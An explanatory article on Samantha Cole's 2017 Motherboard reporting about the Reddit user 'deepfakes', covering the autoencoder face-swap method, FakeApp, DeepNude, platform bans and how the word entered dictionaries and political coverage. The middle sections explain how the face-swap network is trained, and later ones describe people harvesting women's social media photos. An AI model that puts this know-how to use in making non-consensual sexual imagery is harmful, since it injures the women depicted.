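# Samantha Cole's 2017 Motherboard reporting on deepfakes

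## The December 2017 article and the software it described

On 11 December 2017, Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*. Cole reported that an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos with machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The username later became the common word for such videos, and then for AI forgeries of real people in general.

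Reddit is a collection of forums, called subreddits, each with its own subject. Motherboard was Vice's science and technology site, where Cole wrote about sexuality, online culture and the adult industry. Vice filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and that year Cole and three Motherboard colleagues, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, founded the news site 404 Media.

Faked nude pictures of celebrities were an old genre by 2017. Hobbyists used Photoshop to paste famous faces onto strangers' naked bodies, and Cole noted that the results had an ardent fan base. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook's AI group, dates face swapping in photographs back more than 150 years. Swapping faces in video was harder, but computer scientists had done it. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) names a 2011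 system by Kevin Dale and colleagues as one of the first automatic methods. That system modeled both faces in 3D from ordinary footage and warped one onto the other. Film studios could get better results with money and a visual-effects crew. Cole reported on a hobbyist who swapped faces in video by himself, using free software.

### How the story reached Motherboard

In *Subtlefakes*, an article for 404 Media, Maiberg (2026) recalled waiting for a train to the Vice office when the lead arrived in a Twitter message from someone who had seen a clip on Reddit. The clip was a short GIF from the start of a pornographic video, in which a woman on a bed talked to the camera. Her face looked like that of Gal Gadot, the star of *Wonder Woman*.

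Maiberg wrote this almost nine years after the event, but it fits what Cole wrote much earlier. In a 2018 Vice essay, *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, Cole described tracking the user down with her editors. *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future*, a 2018 Science Friday radio broadcast, gives a shorter version in which Cole, then an assistant editor, found the videos on Reddit.

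The user deepfakes posted his work openly on Reddit. According to Cole's essay for Vice, in December 2017 it was popular only on a subreddit where people edited female celebrities' faces onto still photographs of porn performers. Timothy Anderson of Stanford dates r/deepfakes to 2 November 2017, which would mean that the user already had his own forum by December. Cole communicated with him briefly, and only by Reddit direct message. He described himself as a programmer interested in machine learning, not a professional researcher. He would not give his name, and he stopped answering once the story had grown.

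So the article's account of how he made the videos relies largely on what he told Cole. But she also asked an outside researcher about the technique, and the code that later circulated provides a further check.

### What Cole reported

The article opens with the Gadot video, in which the user deepfakes had replaced the performer's face in an existing pornographic film with an approximation of Gadot's. Cole thought it was believable at a glance but unlikely to fool anyone who looked closely. The face sometimes failed to track the head, and the eyes and mouth did not quite match the words. Occasionally a box appeared around the face, with the original picture showing through. Cole wrote that other videos by the same user were more convincing. He had posted some with the faces of three other actresses and a singer.

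He told Cole that he had built the software with the open-source libraries Keras and TensorFlow. TensorFlow is Google's free machine learning toolkit, and Keras is a simpler layer on top of it for building neural networks. He got pictures of the women from publicly available sources, including Google image search, stock photographs and YouTube videos.

Alex Champandard, an artificial intelligence researcher, told Cole by email that a decent consumer graphics card could do the processing in hours and an ordinary processor in days. "This is no longer rocket science," he said. Later measurements roughly match his estimates. Dolhansky's group reported that training for one pair of faces took about a day on a single graphics card, and Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) reported in *MesoNet* that it took several days on conventional processors.

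Champandard called for "a very loud and public debate" about how easy forgery had become, and he hoped that detection tools and better internet policy would follow. He also predicted, prematurely, that within a few months people would be unable to tell forgeries from real footage. In an experiment that Rössler and colleagues published in 2019, 143 participants, most of them computer science students, looked at stills for a few seconds each and judged whether they were real. They were right 72 per cent of the time on uncompressed pictures and 61 per cent on heavily compressed ones, where guessing would have scored 50. Some of the fakes were face-swaps made by deep learning, and the rest were either face-swaps made with conventional computer graphics or pictures in which a program had changed a person's expression but not the identity. The results are therefore only a rough guide to deepfakes,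 but they suggest that people were already unreliable at judging the sort of compressed video they see online.

Cole contacted the managers or publicists of all five women but had received no reply by publication. The objections in the article therefore come from people in the pornography business, whose work the user deepfakes had also taken. The performer Grace Evangeline said that porn stars were used to seeing their videos on free sites without permission, but that she had never seen anything like this. She said consent had to be there "in private life as well as consent on film". Alia Janine, who had retired after 15 years in the industry, watched the Gadot video and called it "really disturbing". She saw it as disrespectful to both the performers in the original film and the actresses whose faces now covered theirs.

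Cole asked the programmer whether he had thought about consent, revenge porn and blackmail. He answered that people can misuse any technology and that nobody can stop them. He compared his software to the visual effects that had recreated the actor Paul Walker in *Furious 7* after Walker's death, and said the main difference was how easily anyone could now do the same. He did not think it was bad for more ordinary people to take part in machine learning research. This familiar defence of open tools did not address Evangeline's objection to what he himself had made and posted.

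Cole, too, worried mainly about how easy it was becoming to make such videos. She noted that people had uploaded 24 billion selfies to Google Photos in 2015–2016, and imagined an amateur programmer making a fake sex tape of someone he wanted to harass. She wrote "on the verge" because in December 2017 a person still needed a working knowledge of deep learning to do this.

The article may confuse readers today because it uses "deepfakes" as the pseudonym of a man, who posts videos and answers questions but declines to identify himself. Cole calls the videos "fake porn" or "face-swap" and never calls anything "a deepfake".

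### How the face-swap worked

The programmer told Cole that he had "just found a clever way to do face-swap." From a few hundred pictures of a face, he could generate millions of distorted ones and train a network on them. He said that if he then fed in someone else's face, the network would turn it into the face it had trained on, because "the network will think it's just another distorted image."

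The Reddit user never wrote up his method as a research paper, and much of what is known about it comes from the software that people passed around afterwards, some of them through FakeApp, a January 2018 program for users who could not write code themselves. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the network he released, which is a kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. During training, the software repeatedly compares each rebuilt image with the original and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference.

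The Reddit user's version had one encoder and two decoders. Call the celebrity A and the performer in the existing film B. Write $E$ for the encoder, $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the decoders, $x_A$ and $x_B$ for cropped pictures of the two faces, and $w$ for a random warp that pushes a face slightly out of shape. All the pictures go through the same encoder, but A's then go only to $D_A$ and B's only to $D_B$. Training tries to bring about

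$$D_A(E(w(x_A))) \approx x_A \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_B(E(w(x_B))) \approx x_B$$

by minimising the error between the two sides of each expression. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, describe that error as the absolute difference between the input face and the rebuilt one. The equations in Mirsky and Lee omit the warp, which they mention only as a feature of a later program built on the same network. The programmer's remark about distorted images is a good reason to think that he used something like it from the start.

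Nothing in this training shows the network a swapped face. It needs no pictures of A and B in matching poses either, only a pile of each. The swap comes afterwards, from plugging the parts together the other way:

$$D_A(E(x_B))$$

B's face goes in through the common encoder and comes out through A's decoder.

In the original version, according to Afchar and colleagues, the encoder takes a colour image 64 pixels wide and 64 high. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The encoder reduces these to 1,024, a twelfth as many. Suppose that in one frame of the film B has turned her head to the left, with her mouth half open and a lamp to her right. The encoder turns the frame into 1,024 numbers, from which $D_A$ produces 12,288 new ones. These form a picture of A with her head to the left, her mouth half open and the light on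 the same side.

The output keeps B's expression but takes on A's identity because the code is too short to hold everything about a picture. It is best used for whatever differs from one picture to the next, such as the turn of the head, the mouth and the light, which $D_A$ cannot supply. The shape of A's nose is the same in every picture that $D_A$ has to rebuild, so the decoder can store it and the code can leave it out. Because both decoders work from one encoder, a number that stands for an open mouth in B's pictures tends to stand for an open mouth in A's as well. Afchar and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition rather than a proof, and so does Dolhansky's team. Afchar's team supports it with the observation that a longer code improves fine detail but makes the output start to resemble the input face, as one would expect if B's features were now passing through the code.

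The warp also helps, because $D_A$ is trained to restore A's true proportions from codes of slightly distorted faces. B's face is, in effect, another slightly distorted face, so $D_A$ corrects it toward A. This is what the programmer meant by "just another distorted image".

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026), a survey of later techniques, points out that the method needs fresh training for every pair of people. It also needed many pictures. Mirsky and Lee list 2,000 to 5,000 portraits for tools of this family, well above the "hundreds" that the programmer mentioned to Cole. For this software, an actress with hours of interviews on YouTube was a much easier subject than someone with a dozen holiday photographs.

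The faults that Cole saw in the Gadot video probably came from the steps before and after the network generates the face. The software finds the face in each frame, crops and straightens it, uses the network to make a new face at a small fixed size, then stretches the result to fit and pastes it in. Li and colleagues found visible seams, mismatched colours and rectangular pasting masks in early face-swap collections. Some of the masks failed to cover the original face completely, which would leave a box with the old picture showing through, as in the Gadot video. The stretching also leaves marks regular enough that Yuezun Li and Siwei Lyu built a detector on them in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* (2018).

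A code of 1,024 numbers loses fine detail such as lips and teeth first, so the new face is a little blurred and less expressive than the one it replaces. The basic method also treats each frame separately, without keeping it consistent with the next, while the soundtrack stays unchanged. Small errors in the shape of the lips therefore make the speech and mouth look mismatched. The swap can fail altogether for a few frames when a hand or hair crosses the face. Dolhansky's team also describes "double eyebrows", which appear when the mask stops at the brow and leaves the original pair visible above the new one.

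### Nvidia's research and the GAN question

The Reddit user deepfakes used an autoencoder, although popular explanations often state that the first deepfakes came from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The Reddit user's network, as Mirsky and Lee describe it, has no discriminator. It only compares a rebuilt face with the original. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* classifies the technique as an autoencoder method, and Dolhansky and colleagues treat GAN-based face-swapping as a separate group of methods. The mistake is understandable, since other programmers soon added adversarial training to the same design, and one popular variant had "GAN" in its name.

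Nvidia, the graphics chip maker, may be a second source of confusion. In a Reddit thread that Cole quoted, the user deepfakes compared his algorithm to one by Nvidia researchers that could turn a summer scene into a winter one. The researchers declined to comment to Cole on this use of their work. The description fits *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (Liu, Breuel and Kautz, 2017), which Li and colleagues cite as the basis of the face-swapping tools.

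The software closely resembles a system that Liu and colleagues designed to translate between two kinds of picture, such as sunny streets and rainy ones, without having pictures of the same street in both kinds of weather. They assumed that two corresponding pictures could share one code, so a program could encode a picture of the first kind and decode it as the second. Replacing the two kinds of weather with two people's faces gives $D_A(E(x_B))$. Liu and colleagues also tried their system on faces, among other things.

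The Nvidia team's model, however, was at least partly a GAN. It had two encoders that shared only their last few layers, and a discriminator for each kind of picture. The team argued that sharing layers would not by itself make the codes match, and that adversarial training was also needed. The Reddit code worked without adversarial training, probably because it shared the whole encoder and because two cropped and straightened faces are far more alike than a satellite photograph and a street map, another pair the Nvidia team worked on. Consistent with this, Dolhansky and colleagues found that their face-swaps tended to come out better when the two people already looked similar.

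## The follow-up reports and Reddit's ban

On 24 January 2018, about six weeks after her first article, Cole reported that thousands of people were making face-swapped pornography. She wrote that production had "exploded" since December, according to *AI fake porn could cast any of us* (2018), a summary of her report by the security company Sophos. The main change was FakeApp, a free desktop program by a Reddit user called deepfakeapp.

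### FakeApp and the first private targets

Users of the original code had to install the programming language Python and several software libraries. FakeApp was a single Windows program that prepared the training pictures, trained the network and produced the finished fake. The Register's *FYI*, an article from the same week, lists what else a user needed: an Nvidia graphics card, Nvidia's software for running calculations on it, three or four gigabytes of disk space, and hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target. Dazed's *The crackdown on AI-assisted fake porn is starting* puts the processing time for one brief clip at eight to 12 hours.

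The maker told Motherboard that he or she wanted to simplify the program further. A user would choose a video, download a network already trained on a particular face from a public library, and swap the faces with one button. This would have spared people the wait and the work of collecting pictures. It was harder than it sounds because the original method trains on both faces together, so a network from the library would probably still have needed some training on the performer in each new film.

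Deepfakeapp told The Register that they were not the user deepfakes, though the two seem to have worked together to some degree. Asked about misuse, deepfakeapp said nobody could stop people from doing what they wanted with the tool, and "unfortunately that means some will abuse it". The user deepfakes had given Cole much the same answer in December.

Motherboard soon found people using the app on women they knew. Engadget's *AI-powered face swapping has taken a dystopian turn* summarised that second report on 26 January. Some makers downloaded all the photographs from a woman's social media accounts, then used a web service to find a porn performer with a similar face. IBTimes UK's *Deepfakes* reported that one had taken hundreds of pictures from a classmate's Instagram and Facebook pages. Another wanted to make a video of an ex-girlfriend but had no good footage of her, only "a lot of good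 photos". The need for so many pictures had seemed to protect people who were not famous, but a few years of Instagram posts could supply enough. However, a user on the chat service Discord wrote that the method worked well only on simple videos without much head movement.

### Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter

Discord acted first. On Friday 26 January, it closed a server, or group of chat channels, called "deepfakes", where people shared videos and pictures for training. Business Insider's *Discord just shut down a chat group dedicated to sharing porn videos* reports that Discord closed it shortly after the outlet contacted the company, and that about 150 users had been logged in that day. The server's rules allowed members to use the faces of celebrities and public figures but not those of children or "amateurs".

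At the end of January, clips began to vanish from Gfycat, a site for short silent videos where many members of r/deepfakes stored their work. Some suspected copyright complaints, but others pointed out that even failed fakes that looked like no one had been removed. The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reports Gfycat's confirmation that it was removing the clips deliberately. According to Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun*, Gfycat had no explicit rule on revenge porn and relied on a general right to remove "objectionable" material. What prompted Gfycat to act is less clear than what prompted Discord. The removals followed a week of press coverage. Motherboard's *Twitter Is the Latest Platform to Ban AI-Generated Porn* reports that Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub all took their position within hours of first hearing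 about the practice, but Gfycat's users noticed the deletions before the company explained them.

Pornhub told Motherboard on 6 February that it considered deepfakes nonconsensual and would remove any it became aware of. It had already told Mashable that it was taking down videos that users flagged. This approach did not work well. In April, BuzzFeed's Charlie Warzel found more than 70 deepfakes by searching Pornhub for the word, according to The Next Web's *Pornhub promised to ban ‘deepfakes’ videos. And it failed miserably* (2018).

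Twitter followed Pornhub almost at once. A Motherboard reporter asked the company about an account that posted only deepfakes, and Twitter suspended it within hours. BBC News' *Deepfake pornographic videos banned by Twitter* reports that someone had advertised the account on a Reddit forum six hours before the suspension. Twitter acted under its existing policy, which prohibited intimate pictures and videos produced or distributed without the subject's consent.

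### Reddit's new rule

By then, Reddit had left Motherboard's requests for comment unanswered for 12 days. It closed r/deepfakes on Wednesday 7 February, at about 1 p.m. New York time.

Motherboard's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reports that some members had thought the forum was safe from a ban because it only linked to the videos, which were hosted on Gfycat, Sendvid and Imgur. That argument was weak even under Reddit's older rules. Reddit first prohibited involuntary pornography in 2015, after hackers had stolen and spread nude photographs of celebrities, and that policy covered images "posted or linked to" on the site, as Motherboard reported at the time.

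They had a better argument in the rule's early 2018 wording, which covered images of a person naked or engaged in a sexual act "taken or posted without their permission". Nobody had taken a picture of Gal Gadot naked, and the performer in the video had agreed to be filmed. Reddit had also allowed r/CelebFakes, a forum for Photoshopped nudes of famous women, to operate for years.

Sophos' *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub* quotes the new rule, which explicitly prohibits sexual images of people "apparently created or posted without their permission, including depictions that have been faked". Until that day a single rule had covered both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors, and Reddit now split it in two. Loveridge (2018) explains in *Reddit's New Pornography Rules Includes Ban of 'Fantasy' Minor Content* that the rule on minors also became stricter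 and extended to fantasy content. This rule was relevant to r/deepfakes too, as BBC News had described a backlash among members over reports that some people were making fakes from photographs of children under 16. On the morning of the ban, the forum's moderators had announced that they would report anyone who posted such videos.

The new wording did not mention AI, so it applied equally to hand-made fakes, and Reddit also closed r/CelebFakes and the similar r/YouTubeFakes. It left open r/SFWdeepfakes ("safe for work") and r/videofakes, two offshoots without pornography, as well as r/FakeApp. The ban covered a kind of image, and people could still discuss the software on Reddit.

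Reddit told users that it would rely on "first-party reports", meaning complaints from the people shown, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. People could only report fakes they knew about, and a student whose classmate had made one from her Instagram pictures might never find out, unlike an actress whose fakes had made the news.

Reddit did not say why it acted when it did. In its statement, the company talked about making Reddit a welcoming place. One user quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) thought it "quite clear" that the attention had forced the company to enforce its rules. The timing is circumstantial evidence for this, since Reddit acted last, after four other companies and two weeks of bad press. The evidence is stronger for Discord and Twitter, which acted within hours of a reporter's question about a particular server or account.

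### Did the coverage spread the abuse?

The same attention may have brought people to the forum. On 25 January r/deepfakes had 15,000 members, according to The Next Web's *Redditors are still fapping to fake celebrity porn created by AI* (2018). *FYI* gives more than 17,000 for the same week. The forum had about 90,000 members when Reddit closed it on 7 February. From The Next Web's figure, it grew roughly sixfold in 13 days, an average of about 5,800 members a day.

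FakeApp does not easily explain all of this growth. DW dates the app's release to early January and Cole dates it to mid-January, so it had been available for one to three weeks when the forum still had only 15,000 members. Membership rose steeply later, while news outlets in several countries were describing the forum by name, which is some evidence that the coverage increased its audience.

The figures cannot settle the matter, though. An app may take weeks to spread by word of mouth, and every convincing clip advertised it. Cole's January report was also largely about FakeApp, so even a daily count would not separate people who came because of the article from people who came for the program. Nor does the number of subscribers show how many people made or watched the videos. Some subscribers will have been curious readers or other journalists, and many viewers will never have subscribed.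 Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos* mentions more than 100,000 reported downloads of FakeApp, which is a closer measure of how many people made videos, but many people who download a program that needs hundreds of pictures and a night of processing never finish anything with it.

Accounts conflict on whether r/deepfakes existed before the press noticed it. Anderson dates the forum to 2 November 2017 and says it drew several thousand visitors before Motherboard wrote about it. Motherboard's story on the ban says the user deepfakes posted his work in r/CelebFakes, and his fans set up r/deepfakes in the weeks after Motherboard discovered him in December. *FYI* said in late January that the forum had appeared two months earlier and that he had created it himself.

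The forum seems more likely to have opened in November. Anderson gives an exact day, which suggests that he or someone else looked it up, and *FYI* roughly agrees with him. Motherboard mentioned the order of events only in passing, in a news story about something else. Perhaps the forum opened in November and stayed small until the December article. That would fit Cole's memory of where the videos were popular in December, but not Anderson's account of thousands of early visitors. If the November date is right, Motherboard's article did not prompt the forum's creation, but it may well have helped the forum grow.

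### DeepNude

A case from 2019 is a cleaner test, because a single outlet broke the story and the app had been on sale for only a few days. On 26 June, Cole (2019) reported in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* on DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude rather than swapping faces. Its anonymous maker, who called himself Alberto, had built it on pix2pix, a published method for turning one kind of picture into another, and said he had trained it on more than 10,000 photographs of naked women. The program needed one picture and one click, and took about 30 seconds. The free version put a large watermark over the result, while the $50 version put only the word "FAKE" in a corner, where anyone could crop it out.

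Visitors flooded the site after the article appeared, and the server crashed. The next day Alberto withdrew the app. He says in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (Cole, 2019) that he had expected a few sales a month and "never thought it would become viral".

Cole's article had included five photographs of celebrities, each beside the nude that DeepNude had made from it. Motherboard had censored the nudes, but readers, academics and colleagues objected that they could still hurt the women pictured. The editors removed the pictures on 27 June, about two hours before they added news of the app's withdrawal, and wrote that they regretted the error.

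Critics also objected to the story itself. Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019), by Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon, reports that Kelly Ellis, a software engineer, and a few others thought Cole had made an obscure, harmful app go viral. They were right about the attention, since the crash and Alberto's own statement both point to the article. Withdrawing the app did not undo this, because DeepNude ran offline and anyone who had a copy could pass it on. Motherboard's *Discord Just Banned a Server Selling DeepNude* describes people offering a modified version for a $20 "donation", payable in Amazon gift cards or Bitcoin.

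It is harder to say whether the article led to more women being harmed than if it had never been published. Alberto was already advertising to customers, and without the story he might have gone on selling for months. The crash must also have kept many curious visitors from getting a copy. But nobody knows how many visitors did get one, or how many of the later copies came from them.

Cole answered the criticism in an email to Bateyko and McCammon. She wrote that reporters decide all day, every day, what is newsworthy, what is a bid for attention by bad actors and what is too small to cover: "It is our core job as journalists." Her description of the work is fair, but it does not explain why an app a few days old was big enough to cover. Bateyko and McCammon say she was confident that platforms would act against DeepNude once she had written about it, as they had against deepfakes. Discord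 and the code-sharing site GitHub did act against it.

Bateyko and McCammon wanted journalists to keep covering such stories, but recommended that newsrooms illustrate them without samples of the product. They also recommended permanently labeling any manipulated picture that newsrooms do print, because search engines show pictures without their captions. They wanted reporters to spend less time on the programmer's point of view and more on the people harmed. Cole's article had quoted critics of the app, but it also included Alberto's explanation that advertisements for X-ray glasses had inspired him as a child.

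They also advised journalists to delay a story where that limits harm, and to link sparingly. Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic compared the problem to reporting on stolen credit card numbers, where journalists do not link to the forum that has them. Albert worried most about links to GitHub, where anyone can copy code freely. Cole's colleague Joseph Cox already worked this way. He checked that copies of DeepNude were gone from GitHub before he published a story about their removal.

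### What the bans left standing

The bans of 2018 removed the most visible meeting places but did less to remove the videos. Gfycat said a month after its purge that it had an AI tool for catching fakes, yet Motherboard later found well-known deepfakes of three celebrities still on the site at their old addresses. Before Reddit closed r/deepfakes, its members had discussed moving to Russian social networks or a distributed site that no company could shut down. By January 2019, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), deepfake makers were targeting everyday women as well as celebrities, using photographs from the web.

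The most successful site for deepfakes after Reddit's ban was MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018 and had about 12 million users a month by November 2023. Besides hosting videos, it had a forum where people paid for custom deepfakes, mostly of public figures but sometimes of people they knew.

Mr. Deepfakes shut down in May 2025. According to the closing notice, reported in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media did not know which provider had withdrawn or why. Der Spiegel had said in January that it had identified the person behind the site, and three days after the shutdown CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets published an investigation linking a Canadian pharmacist to it. The journalists' inquiries may have alarmed the provider,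 but no public evidence connects them to its withdrawal.

Whatever the reason, a company that most visitors had never heard of apparently shut down a site that was still running seven years after Reddit's ban. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College, with Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan of Lancaster University, studied how many such sites depend on companies of this kind. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes their paper, which appeared on 30 September 2026. Over six weeks in February and March, the researchers collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts, then narrowed them to 88 sites actively hosting non-consensual intimate imagery. Most of the imagery showed actresses, singers, K-pop idols and other famous women, or women in politics and activism. The researchers then used public tools such as WHOIS, which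 looks up the registration records of web addresses, to find out which companies served each site.

The sites relied mainly on five technology suppliers. Cloudflare provided the most services, including hosting and the systems that direct visitors to sites and deliver pages quickly. Google supplied advertising space and, for most of the sites, the certificates that browsers need for a secure connection. Namecheap was the main seller of their web addresses, Proton ran mail servers, and most sites managed their pages with WordPress.

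These companies also serve much of the ordinary web, so the result does not show that operators of abusive sites prefer them. The sample leans toward sites whose operators want them found, because keyword searches miss private chat groups, where fakes of classmates and former partners are more likely to circulate. But the study does show that operators run these sites openly and buy standard services from companies whose terms forbid illegal use.

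Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not answer Cole's questions. Google said it could not investigate without a list of the sites, and that it prohibits advertising on such material. A WordPress spokesperson objected that WordPress is free software that anyone can install, and that its makers have no control over sites hosted elsewhere. Farid replied that WordPress.com, which Automattic runs, does host millions of sites. Both statements are true, so Automattic can close a site on its own servers but cannot stop people from using the software on another company's.

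## How "deepfake" became a common word and the coverage turned to politics

The Reddit user deepfakes opened his account on 26 September 2017, according to Wiktionary's entry for *deepfake*, and within four months people were using his name as a common noun. The name was a play on "fake" and "deep learning", which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Wiktionary dates the opening of r/deepfakes to 2 November and cites an archived copy of the forum's own page, which is better evidence than any of the press accounts.

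### From a username to a noun

Two days after Cole's December article, someone on Twitter linked to it with the hashtag #DeepFake, according to *deepfake* (2026) on the word-history site Wordorigins. Wiktionary's earliest example of the noun is dated 17 December and comes from a thread on r/deepfakes about whether the videos were legal. The writer expected people to use the technology to harass others, especially women, but thought that anyone who tried to pass off "a deep fake" as real would look like an idiot. On 8 January 2018 deepfakeapp announced FakeApp as a tool for "creating deepfakes", and explained to newcomers that these were "neural network-generated faceswap videos".

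Reddit users coined the noun "deepfake", and journalists picked it up later in January. Cole was among the first to print it, writing in her report of the 24th that Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had told her deepfakes were still hard to make. Complex observed that month that on Reddit the word had become synonymous with the videos. Merriam-Webster's *Words We're Watching* traces the word's first appearance in Nexis, a database of news publications, to a Guardian article of 25 January. The reporter, Alex Hern, still used it only as the hobbyist's name and called the videos "face-swapped pornography". A week later The Independent put "'deepfake' footage" in a headline, and on 5 March The New York Times wrote of "what's known as a 'deepfake'".

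The meaning of "deepfake" had already begun to widen. On 21 February, two weeks after Reddit closed r/deepfakes, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote about deepfakes on Lawfare, a blog about national security law. They defined the term as "digital manipulation of sound, images, or video to impersonate someone". Their definition included forged audio and did not mention pornography.

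### Dictionaries and searches

Dictionaries adopted the word quickly. Good Reading's January 2019 article on the Macquarie Dictionary's new Australian words was headlined *Deepfakes, Dark kitchens, and Big Dick Energy*. Collins defined it as both a noun and a verb in 2019, according to Stylist's *Hopepunk, non-binary and deepfake*. Merriam-Webster, which had noted that most words take years to qualify, added it in April 2020. The Oxford English Dictionary added it in 2023. Mental Floss' *17 Terms That Just Got Added to the Oxford English Dictionary* quotes its definition as media "digitally manipulated to replace one person's likeness convincingly with that of another", often maliciously.

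That is still a face-swap, more or less. The current entry in Merriam-Webster's *deepfake* is broader and covers any image or recording that someone has convincingly altered to misrepresent what a person did or said. None of these definitions mentions pornography. Dictionary.com's informal note, *deepfake*, whose examples date from January 2020, does mention it, but adds that people seemed to be using the word for altered media in general, with or without neural networks. (Dictionary.com and Merriam-Webster both repeat the GAN mistake.)

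Researchers broadened the word's meaning further. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) reviews 659 academic papers that define the term. Only 23 date from 2018 and 2019, and none of those dealt only with harmless uses. By 2022 one group was using "deepfake" for X-rays of arthritic knees it had generated as training data for medical software.

Dictionary dates, which point to 2019 or 2020, are a better guide than search data to when the word became established. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a term, and put the start at 1 January 2018. An article from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic puts the peak in 2021, when an openly fake Tom Cruise became popular on TikTok. Hive Mind's *Technological sophistication and the difficulty of detecting deepfakes* puts it in early 2023. The two peaks are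 probably compatible, because Google scores each month against the busiest one in the period charted, and the Czech article appeared before 2023. Together they suggest that searches kept growing after the word had entered dictionaries. But people also search for "deepfake" to find the videos, so a busy month need not mean that more people were learning the word.

### The turn to politics

Wahl-Jorgensen, of Cardiff University, and Carlson, of the University of Minnesota, studied how journalists wrote about deepfakes between 1 January 2018 and 1 July 2019. They searched Nexis for English-language stories of at least 500 words that used "deepfake" or "deep fake" three times or more, and found 648. They removed duplicates, press releases, student newspapers and irrelevant stories, most of which were technical accounts of how the software worked. That left 387 stories, 226 from American outlets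 and 71 from British ones.

In January and early February 2018 the stories were about Reddit and pornography. Coverage then turned "swiftly" to politics, a shift Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson connect with a video by the director Jordan Peele. Peele made it with BuzzFeed News as a warning about the technology, and it showed Barack Obama appearing to call Donald Trump a "dipshit". But the video came out in April, two months after Chesney and Citron's post, so it cannot have started the shift. It more likely added to the political coverage, because newspapers and broadcasters now had a political deepfake to show. Coverage focused on pornography again only at the very end of the period, with DeepNude.

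Journalists had very few malicious political deepfakes to report on, so they described imaginary ones. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson call this "conjectured specificity", meaning detailed scenarios of things that had not happened. The Times of London asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea. The Washington Post wrote that a fake video could set off riots or swing elections. Some newsrooms made their own deepfakes as examples. Australia's ABC made one of the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the Mail on Sunday made one of an anti-Brexit actress promoting Brexit.

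Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson think these scenarios also served journalists' interests. If the public can no longer believe video, it needs professionals to check what is real, and many proposed remedies relied on fact-checkers and trusted news outlets. This is plausible, but journalists who were simply worried about deepfakes would have written much the same stories. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson also found that most coverage focused on the technology and its abuses, with little about journalism's response.

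Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson's study cannot show how much political coverage displaced coverage of sexual abuse, because they chose to look for civic and journalistic themes. They acknowledge that fake pornography came up in many stories throughout the period. Their search also favored political stories, because the period it covered began after Cole's first article and it would have missed early reports that wrote about "fake porn" or "face-swaps" and mentioned the username only once.

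Gosse and Burkell (2020) found that news media described the problem in four ways: deepfakes were too easy to make and distribute, they created false beliefs, they undermined the political process, and they were non-consensual sexual content. Journalists did not emphasize these equally. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power*, cites their study and one by Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim as evidence that coverage often put concerns about misinformation and democracy ahead of sexual abuse.

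### Cole's objection

Cole had made that complaint in 2018, in her essay for Vice. She wrote that in major news outlets, the story "blitzed straight past sex and consent" and into "fake news" territory. She had interviewed a minor YouTube celebrity who was close to tears as she described learning of a deepfake of herself from her middle-school-age viewers, who had come across it and wanted to know if it was really her. Cole traced the videos to male-dominated forums whose members discussed women as datasets and training times. She accepted that people should also talk about fake news and the ethics of AI, but thought they had to start by acknowledging what men had built the technology to do.

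Cole's own reporting had always covered more than sex, however. In her December 2017 article, she warned that it would soon be trivially easy to fake videos of people doing and saying things they never did. In January she phoned Eckersley to ask what the technology meant for society at large. Before Reddit's ban she told NPR's Scott Simon that celebrities and porn performers were easy targets, "but so are politicians", and that this would be hard to sort out "in an era of fake news". Even in her 2018 essay, she referred to a technology "that could start a nuclear war". Cole had helped to introduce the political theme that she later thought had taken over. Her criticism was still consistent with her reporting, because she objected to what other outlets left out, and her own articles had covered both sex and politics.

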